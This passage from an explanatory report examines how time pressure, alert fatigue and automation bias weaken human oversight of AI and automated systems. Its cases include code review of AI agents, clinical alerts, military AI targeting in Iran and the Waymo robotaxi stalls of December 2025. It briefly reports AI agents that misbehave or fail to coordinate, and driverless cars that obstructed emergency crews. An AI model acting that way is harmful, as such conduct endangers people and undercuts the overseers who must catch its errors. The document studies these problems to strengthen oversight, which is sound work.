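Users' settings are clearer evidence that the prompts are a burden. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (instructions typed directly to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An organisation that looked only at answered prompts would miss the decisions users no longer make because they turned the prompts off.

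### Whether code reviewers became careless or learned to trust

Reviewers' habits may also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' proposed changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

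Over the same period, comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The median time between an agent proposing a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload best fits this pattern of changes waiting longer and then being inspected less. But the records don't show how long anyone spent reading the changes.

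Another possibility is that the reviewers had learned, correctly, that the code deserved more trust. Yu and colleagues considered several versions of this explanation:

- If the reviewers had simply become more lenient, they should also have approved more code written by people. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This makes general leniency unlikely, but it is also what one would expect if the agents were improving.
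- If the agents had started to propose smaller and easier changes, the typical size should have fallen, but it stayed about the same. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, however.
- If the agents had improved over time, approvals should have followed the calendar. They followed each reviewer's experience more closely. But reviewers who also give the agents their tasks may learn to ask for things the agents do well, so the code they receive could improve with their own experience.

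The fall in comments also does not prove that reviewers are inspecting code less closely. Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more code but keep inspecting it as closely. That may be true, but better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and people generally write fewer comments when approving a change than when requesting corrections.

The study therefore shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not that they missed more errors. It did not measure the code's quality, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge is a crucial limitation. Even at the end, the reviewers approved less than half of what they saw. To find out whether their trust was justified, researchers would need to trace later faults to the changes the reviewers had approved. If faults per approved change stayed level or fell as approvals rose, the reviewers were probably right to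 relax.

### What overridden hospital alerts show about missed danger

Hospitals have more experience of this problem than software firms do. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may show an alert about an allergy, a dangerous combination or a wrong dose, which the doctor can override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

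Like an approval rate, an override rate does not show how much danger people missed. Suppose two hospitals each get 1,000 alerts, 50 of them important, and doctors at both override 950, a rate of 95%. Doctors at the first hospital override only the unimportant alerts, while doctors at the second override alerts at random and miss about 47 of the 50 important ones.

Somebody has to examine the overridden alerts individually to tell such hospitals apart. In the studies that did this, experts judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending partly on the type of alert. One of them, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, sampled 496 overrides by the primary-care clinicians who overrode most often, and experts considered 68% appropriate. Many of the remaining overrides put patients at risk of specific harms, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. All five studies in the review that looked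 at harm to patients reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

Clinicians are right to override many alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 7.3% of 382 alerts at one hospital were clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found that clinicians at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, often after someone had recorded the allergy.

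The clinicians overrode allergy alerts almost as often when the reaction was potentially life-threatening (98.5%) as when it was not (98.9%). They may have known that these patients could tolerate the drugs, or they may have stopped reading the alerts. We can't tell which from their stated reasons, because doctors told Masud and colleagues that they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. An auditor should not treat a completed reason box as proof that anyone thought about the decision.

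If doctors stop reading alerts, it may be more because they face many at once than because they have been seeing them for a long time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both ideas in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using records from 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They also accepted fewer when a larger share of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients or visits they handled made no clear difference.

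Acceptance of the clinic's new reminders did not start high and then decline, as simple habituation would predict. However, this part of the study covered only six reminders and 46 clinicians, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to a new alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also compared clinicians' averages, so those who got the most reminders may have differed in other ways. The results still give an organisation a reason to count prompts and repeated prompts per case, as well as cases per reviewer.

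## Giving people enough time to challenge a decision

To challenge a decision that looks wrong, a reviewer has to find out whether it is wrong, work out what it should have been and get it changed. Agreeing with the decision usually takes none of these steps, so reviewers who are short of time may be tempted to agree.

### What a challenge needs

A reviewer at the public agency who thinks the software has wrongly suspended a payment needs evidence from outside the software, time to form a view, the authority to lift the suspension, and a way to disagree that doesn't cause them too much trouble. Targets and deadlines can weaken all four.

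Reviewers can easily skip looking for independent evidence. Suppose the software suspends a payment because the claimant's address doesn't match a tax record. A reviewer who reads only the software's summary can confirm the mismatch, but has to phone the claimant or open another database to learn that the tax record is out of date. An explanation from the AI doesn't replace that check. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw explanations written by a language model relied on its predictions more often, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and their overall accuracy barely changed.

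A target can also penalize reviewers for disagreeing with the system. Suppose it takes four minutes to uphold a suspension and 14 to lift one, because lifting it requires the reviewer to gather evidence and write down reasons. If one suspension in five is wrong, the average is six minutes, as before, and a target of ten cases an hour looks fair. But a reviewer whose batch contains more errors, and who rightly lifts three suspensions in ten, will complete only 8.6 cases an hour, while a colleague who upholds everything will complete 15. A manager who ranks reviewers by speed will rank the colleague higher. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore counts overseers as having authority only if overriding carries "no career cost under a throughput metric".

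Deadlines rarely take away a reviewer's formal authority to overturn a decision, but they can make it impossible to use. For example, if lifting a suspension requires a manager's signature and the manager is free only in the afternoon, a reviewer with a noon deadline can uphold the suspension but can't lift it.

### What patent examiners do with less time

The best evidence on how time affects decisions comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to reject it has to grant it.

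When the patent office promotes examiners to a higher pay grade, it usually cuts the hours they get for each application by roughly 10% to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, using more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. The table shows, in percentage points, how the same examiners' decisions changed between grades 7 and 14.

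| Measure | Change | Change after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | +18.6 | +10.3 |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner found | −5.1 | −2.0 |
| Share of rejections that call the invention obvious | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| US patents that Europe and Japan also granted | not given | −7.0 |

With less time, examiners searched less and granted more patents. They were also less likely to reject applications for obviousness, which takes the most time to show because it often means piecing together several earlier documents. The extra patents seem to have been weaker, since the European and Japanese offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application, granted patents for fewer of the same inventions. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the US office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time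 per application as a grade 7 examiner.

Senior and junior examiners might differ for reasons other than time, since senior examiners might be more lenient people, get easier applications, or have grown lax over the years. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with themselves, and supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical group. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down while examiners stayed in the same grade, whereas growing laxity would have pushed them up. Pay rises within a grade, which did not change examiners' hours, brought no such jump.

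Promotion can also bring lighter supervision, and examiners in the top grades may sign off their own work, which could explain part of the increase in grants. But grants also rose at earlier promotions, and lighter supervision wouldn't explain why the slowest kind of rejection fell most.

A follow-up study makes time a more convincing explanation. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), Frakes and Wasserman looked at patents on secondary features of drugs, such as whether the patient takes a capsule or uses a gel. After an examiner was promoted, the estimated chance that such a patent was valid dropped by 10 percentage points. Patents on active ingredients, which are easier to check, showed no such drop. In 2010 the office gave every examiner two more hours per application, and the validity of secondary patents rose. Examiners got those hours without being promoted, so changes in supervision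 at promotion can't explain the improvement, although something else that happened in 2010 might.

Validity returned to its earlier level within a year of a promotion, although examiners still had fewer hours than before. They apparently learned to do better work in the time they had. An organisation that cuts review time should therefore expect the most mistakes in the first few months, and a good result a year later doesn't show that the cut did no harm.

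Time pressure can also lead patent examiners to reject applications. Examiners have quotas to meet every two weeks, and NBER's *Deadline Effects on Productivity* (2024), a summary of another study by Frakes and Wasserman, reports that as the deadline approached, they issued more first-round rejections that were easily reversed. A weak rejection finished that round of review and postponed the real decision. In 2011 the patent office began rewarding short average review times. Afterward, the number of reviews completed on the last day of a quota period fell by about half, the spike in weak rejections almost disappeared, and agreement with the European office's decisions did not change.

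Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, generalises from the promotion study that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time per item. The deadline study suggests instead that people under pressure favour whichever answer lets them finish soonest. For the agency's reviewers, that answer would be to uphold the suspension, which is the harsher decision for the claimant.

### Automation bias

Someone reviewing an AI system's output starts with an answer, whereas a patent examiner has to form a view of an application. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Unlike habituation, it doesn't depend on repeated prompts and can affect how a person responds to the first recommendation they see.

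*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The correct suggestions probably helped, so these gaps may overstate how much harm the wrong ones did.

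Comparing people with and without AI advice on the same cases avoids that problem. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified samples of light and dark cells, and a simulated AI got one type of sample wrong. In the first phase, people working alone misclassified 4% of these samples, while those with the AI's advice misclassified 35%. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes reduced this only to 32%. The warning made more difference in the second phase, when people misclassified 24% without it and 15% with it.

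The size of the effect varies widely. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, found that correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 among students. Based on the overall figures, the feedback would improve average accuracy if the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time, so an organisation could reasonably adopt such a tool to make better diagnoses. But better average accuracy is a poor reason to rely on the same people to catch the tool's mistakes, because they did worse when the tool was wrong.

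People may also accept advice they distrust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper suggests that accepting a recommendation may save effort, or checking it may be too difficult. It also cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI, so automation bias is not equally strong in every profession or task.

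### AI advice under a ten-second countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects people who have AI advice. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts saw the same images again with an AI system's estimate. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires.

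| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers that changed to match the AI's wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The countdown made the experts rely more on the AI, but it did not make them give up correct answers more often. When they did give up a correct answer, their new estimates were further from the truth with the countdown than without it. This difference comes from only 19 cases in each condition, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether it could be due to chance. Even with only ten seconds, experts who had the AI's help were closer to the truth, on average, than experts who had neither help nor a countdown.

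Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at about 7%, because 38 of the 560 answers changed from right to wrong in line with the AI. But the 560 include all the cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. Experts might also have changed some of those 38 answers without the AI, particularly for images close to 25%. The study can't show how many, because nobody did the second round without AI.

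A countdown also differs from the usual time pressure in pathology. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally hurry because they have many cases waiting, and can decide which ones deserve longer.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which reliance increased under time pressure and another in which it decreased. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had more time. It also describes one in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation before making an initial decision.

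More time may make people more independent without making them more accurate. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who took longer over a decision were more likely to reject advice, whether it was right or wrong. They chose how long to take, so harder cases may have both taken longer and caused more doubt. The patent studies avoid this weakness because the patent office set the hours. An organisation that gives its reviewers more time should count wrongly rejected recommendations as well as errors caught.

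### Disputed reports of very short reviews

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused through a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. It cited internal documents showing more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, which would have taken about 100 hours in total at that rate. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors signed off claims in batches.

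Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The company said the system matches codes for routine, low-cost tests, does not use AI, and runs after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. This reply mainly concerns whether the claims needed a doctor's judgement. If a mismatched code is enough to refuse a claim, the company could refuse it by rule, and a doctor's signature adds nothing. But if the decision also depends on the patient's circumstances, 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to look into them.

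The evidence for a similar allegation about Gaza is harder to assess. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, and the main check was reportedly that the target was a man.

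The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from one person's account of their own work. Neither that account nor written rules requiring independent examination can show how long reviews usually took. To find out, outsiders would need records of what analysts opened and for how long.

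### Why a strike rate does not reveal review time

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). This is about 42 an hour. Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that the Pentagon used the AI-powered Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, and that officers supposedly reviewed every target before a strike.

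A limit of 86 seconds per target would apply only if one person did all the checking, and nothing suggests that was the case. Fifty people on duty around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target. Reviewers could also have started before the war. Twenty analysts working eight-hour days for a month beforehand would have had nearly five hours per target. But the number of strikes leaves out any targets that reviewers rejected, so they may have had more than 1,000 to check.

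The pace later fell. Klare cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or a third of the first day's total. The drop would be consistent with a long target list prepared in advance, although US forces might also have slowed for other reasons. Targets that emerge during a war are likely to get a shorter review than fixed sites that planners have studied for years, so an average across both kinds could hide how short some reviews were.

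*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, who considers the time operators have for review "exceedingly small". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control. But neither report gives a measured review time. To calculate one, an investigator would need to know how many people reviewed targets, when they did so and how long each review took. The share of targets they rejected would help show whether their review made any difference.

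### What is known about the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare puts it at more than 170. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. The building had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, which ran the campaign, found that intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school.

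Accounts of AI's role conflict. In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake was a human error in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. O'Connor, writing in late November, notes media reports that also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by then, although lawmakers had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That same month, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said that the investigation had been with a military command for months and that leaders had held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence.

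The public record does not show whether Maven recommended the school as a target, how long anyone spent reviewing it, or whether a longer review would have saved it. An extra hour with the same outdated map would probably have led to the same conclusion. The reviewer needed a recent image of the site or a colleague whose job was to look for civilians.

The US military had been cutting back on that kind of help. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for real-time mapping of civilians and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. Current and former officials told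 Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the policies would have caught this error.

### When faster decisions can be good ones

Military commanders argue that AI improves their decisions as well as speeding them up. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that it helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare also quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that Maven had replaced eight or nine separate systems. An officer who no longer has to search all of them could spend the time saved judging the target.

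Whether this happens depends on how the organisation uses the time saved. Suppose the agency's reviewers spend four of their six minutes on each case gathering documents, and new software cuts that to one. If the target stays at ten cases an hour, they have five minutes to think about each case instead of two. If the agency doubles the target to 20, they still have only two minutes. No published evidence shows which choice US forces made in Iran.

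Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western militaries can't keep their current form of oversight at machine speed, but wants them to redesign and improve it using the same technology. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. Software may speed up the search for evidence on both questions. But Summers points out that no fixed rule settles whether a strike would be wise, so people still need time to weigh the consequences.

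Experts can also decide well with very little time, so a short review is not necessarily a careless one. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they usually recognised a familiar kind of situation and acted on the first workable option, without comparing alternatives. The pathology experiment offers some support, because a ten-second limit increased the experts' average error by less than two points when they worked alone.

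In a 2009 paper, Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was much more sceptical of intuition, agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only when situations follow regular patterns and the expert has learned those patterns through long practice with good feedback. Common address mismatches could meet both conditions if the agency told its reviewers how each case turned out. The reviewers would have no such experience with a new kind of software error, which might look just like a case they had handled correctly many times.

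Officers who approve strikes may never find out who was in the building. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up these errors if it simply copied existing military tasks. Lewis was less concerned about whether a person or a machine makes the decision than about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without that check, an officer who approves thousands of targets can become faster and more confident but no better at spotting a wrong one.

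## Keeping enough spare capacity for surges

A team staffed for average demand is likely to fall short when something disrupts the automated system, because disruptions tend to produce many referrals at once. The same disruptions can also take away the tools people need to handle those referrals. If the agency loses its connection to the tax records, its software can't confirm anyone's address and suspends far more payments, while the reviewers can't look up the records either.

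Copies of one system also tend to fail together. Suppose the agency runs 100 document-collecting agents of a newer, more reliable kind, each with a 5% chance of getting stuck in any hour. An average of five get stuck each hour, and if they do so independently, more than 12 get stuck in only about one hour in 700. A supervisor who spends four minutes on each can help 15 an hour, so with independent failures one person is nearly always enough.

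Now suppose each agent has a 4% chance per hour of getting stuck on its own, but one hour in a hundred brings a fault that stops all of them, such as a change to the website where claimants upload documents. The average is still about five stuck agents an hour, but the shared fault creates 400 minutes of work at once, almost seven hours for one supervisor. There is a 45% chance that this fault would not occur during a trial of 80 working hours.

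The supervisor may be able to fix a shared fault once for all the agents. But they first have to realise that 100 requests have one cause, which is difficult if the screen lists the requests one by one.

### Alarm floods in control rooms

Industrial control rooms have had this problem for decades. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, defines an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can effectively manage them.

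A well-known surge of alarms preceded the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, an account by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, an electrical storm upset several parts of the plant that morning. Staff shut down all but one unit of the cracking plant and tried to keep that one running. A valve there had closed, although the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not leave it normally. The liquid overwhelmed the relief system, and about five hours after the trouble began, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. According to the regulator's full investigation report, published in 1997, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, about one every two and a half seconds.

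Besides the problems with the alarms, HSE lists poor maintenance, a modification nobody had assessed for safety, displays that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

The usual benchmark for alarm rates is the guide EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* lists the guide's limits as an average of one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. IChemE (2021) lists almost the same limits for the international standard IEC 62682. Even if the two operators at Milford Haven had split the alarms evenly, each would have received about 13 times the limit for an upset.

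Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended rates with actual ones:

| | EEMUA limit | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

The figures come from Matrikon, which sells alarm-management software and so had an interest in the problem looking large. In all three industries, the peak was at least 17 times the average rate. The gap was wider at a gas plant in Longford, Australia. Operators there usually got 300 to 400 alarms a day but had 8,500 in one 12-hour shift, nearly 50 times the normal rate. Investigators of a fatal 1998 explosion at the plant found that operators routinely ignored alarms.

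According to the Energy Institute, operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute in an emergency will quickly abandon the alarm list and look for another way to solve the problem. An alarm flood can make the list almost useless, which is worse than the overload in the queueing formulas, where a saturated team still clears cases at its maximum rate.

### How a system stretches or collapses at its limits

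Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls this kind of sudden collapse brittleness. Its opposite, graceful extensibility, is a system's ability to extend its capacity when a surprise demands more than it can normally handle.

The theory assumes that resources are always finite and that conditions keep changing. Every team, machine or organisation therefore has a limited range of responses, which Woods calls its capacity for manoeuvre. Some events will fall outside that range however well people plan, so each unit also needs a way to extend it. Each unit has to manage its risk of saturation, which depends on how much capacity remains relative to what current and upcoming events will require.

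The risk of saturation can differ between days with the same utilisation. The agency's reviewers are busy 80% of the time both on an ordinary Tuesday and on a Tuesday when the software gets a major update at noon. But the risk is much higher on the day of the update, and a manager who knows this can postpone a training session or ask another office to stand by.

No unit can hold enough reserve for every surprise, so in the theory, how well a unit copes depends heavily on its neighbours. A neighbouring team can extend the reviewers' capacity by lending them people or taking some of their cases. It can also reduce that capacity, for example by sending them its difficult cases to meet a target.

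Surfing Complexity's *Adapting to a crunch* (2021), a blog post about the theory, explains that a unit at risk of saturation has to deploy, mobilise or generate capacity. Its example is the shortage of face masks in US hospitals in March 2020. For the agency, deploying might mean moving a reviewer off routine paperwork, mobilising might mean borrowing people from another office, and generating might mean training new reviewers. Training takes weeks, so it helps with a surge that lasts an afternoon only if the agency did it beforehand. Woods (2019) says more generally that responding to surprise requires investment in advance.

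AI agents can also help or hinder the people and systems they work with. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, asks how to design agents that collaborate well when disruptions arise. An agent that postponed a question until its supervisor was free would leave the supervisor more capacity to handle an emergency.

### Falling behind while compensation hides the trouble

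*Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, by Woods and Branlat, describes three ways that systems fail to adapt. One of these is decompensation, in which a system exhausts its ability to respond as problems build on one another. This is dangerous because successful compensation hides how serious the problems have become. For example, an autopilot can keep an aircraft level as ice builds up on one wing by applying more and more correction, so the pilots may see little wrong until it can correct no further.

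The same thing can happen to a review team. Suppose referrals at the agency rise by six an hour, every hour. The three reviewers can check 30 an hour, and their manager helps with up to ten more when necessary. Ignoring the short waits that occur even below capacity, the figures would be:

| Hour | Referrals | Capacity left, including the manager | Backlog at end of hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
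| 2 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 42 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 48 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 54 | 0 | 24 |

The team's remaining capacity was a warning sign from the second hour, but anyone watching only the backlog would see nothing wrong for three hours and little wrong in the fourth. By then the team has no reserve, and help that takes two hours to arrive will come too late to prevent a backlog. Woods therefore recommends being skilled at anticipating problems as the protection against decompensation.

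Another pattern is working at cross-purposes, in which each group does what makes sense for itself but makes things worse overall. If the agency's phone staff responded to a flood of complaints by promising every caller an urgent review, they would shorten their calls but leave the reviewers unable to tell which cases were urgent. The last pattern is getting stuck in outdated behaviours, in which an organisation relies too long on an approach that used to work.

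### When a hospital "goes solid"

Asking neighbours for help works only if they have capacity to spare. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes a hospital where nobody had any. The title is nuclear power slang for a steam boiler filling completely with water. Operators can manage the boiler while it also contains steam, but once it is full of water, its behaviour changes abruptly and it becomes hard to control.

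In Cook and Rasmussen's main example, a surgical team at a large US hospital was finishing a routine operation but had nowhere to send the patient, because the recovery room was full. One of the patients there should have been in intensive care. The intensive care bed they needed held someone well enough for an ordinary ward, and the ward bed held someone ready to go home but waiting for a relative who was late to collect them.

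Hospitals usually have enough slack to prevent this. If intensive care is full, staff can keep a patient in the recovery room or the emergency department for a while. When every unit is full, staff have nowhere to hold the patient, and a minor delay in one unit can disrupt all the others. This hospital was this full for about five weeks.

The shortage also created extra work. Senior managers got involved in decisions about individual beds and kept asking staff for information. Staff had reason to hide spare beds, for instance by claiming that an empty bed was being cleaned, or by keeping a recovered patient in intensive care to save the bed for someone due to have surgery. These tactics protected each unit but kept the hospital full for longer.

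Staff also began to rely on capacity that did not yet exist, and routinely started surgery expecting a bed to become free. In one case, they had already anaesthetised a patient when the intensive care patient who was due to move out got worse, and they had to cancel the operation.

A full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients, so it may do better financially as long as nothing goes badly wrong. In a surge, other teams at the agency may also be too busy to help its reviewers, since the fault that gives the reviewers more suspensions to check will also bring the phone staff more angry callers.

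### Which of these claims can be tested

These accounts rest mostly on case studies, and their claims differ in how easily evidence could prove them wrong.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every unit's capacity is finite | A starting assumption, which no realistic observation would overturn |
| Performance collapses near saturation | Testable by comparing errors or harm at different loads |
| Shrinking reserve gives earlier warning than a growing backlog | Testable by recording both before a series of surges |
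| Help from neighbours prevents collapse | Testable by comparing similar teams with and without such help |
| Adaptive systems fail in three basic ways | Mainly descriptive, because the categories are broad |
| In a full hospital, small delays spread between distant units | Descriptive so far, but testable with records of beds and delays |

The German hospital study supports the claim about collapse because it found that deaths rose sharply above 92.5% occupancy, but it was observational. Cook and Rasmussen describe their model as descriptive and note that the area had few research results. A researcher could test the model by checking whether a late discharge from a ward delays surgery more often when the whole hospital is full than when only that ward is full.

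The three failure patterns are harder to test, because after an accident an investigator can almost always find a group that responded too slowly, two groups that got in each other's way, or a practice that was no longer useful. There would be more reason to trust the patterns if people used them to predict which of several organisations would fail.

Capacity for manoeuvre is also hard to measure. The agency can count how many more referrals its reviewers could check in an hour, but only for familiar kinds of case, because nobody can say in advance how much capacity an unfamiliar fault will require. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about a team's reserves than for calculating how large they should be.

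### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may still ask a remote assistant to confirm its choice before it crosses. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

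SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo recorded 1,593 "stoppages", so the number of cars may be lower if some stopped more than once. There was about one stoppage for every four or five dark signals crossed, although Waymo describes the confirmation requests as occasional. Some of the cars may have stopped for other reasons, such as a blocked road.

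In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve a car in person, and the city's first responders removed at least two themselves. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes city legislator Bilal Mahmood describing fire trucks and buses "stuck behind helpless Waymos".

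The same surge also overwhelmed the fallback for problems with the cars, a hotline that first responders were supposed to call when a car was in their way. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency personnel once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo eventually suspended service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

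Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March 2026. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), it had told the state regulator in January that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". This is consistent with the three known cases, but even a few obstructions can be serious when one delays an ambulance.

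City officials called Waymo's response times unacceptably slow and unreliable. They also objected to first responders having to move its cars, and Waymo agreed that it had relied too much on first responders. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". The distinction between software and management failures is useful, but the software also determined how often the cars asked for help and where they waited for it.

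A shortage of assistants may not fully explain the delay. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculates about other causes, including lost communications and poor systems for sorting requests. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have needed to free certain cars first. A queue that treats each car separately could send an assistant to a car that can't move until the one in front does. Waymo's account supports the idea of a backlog but doesn't show how much of the delay came from too few assistants and how much from poor sorting.

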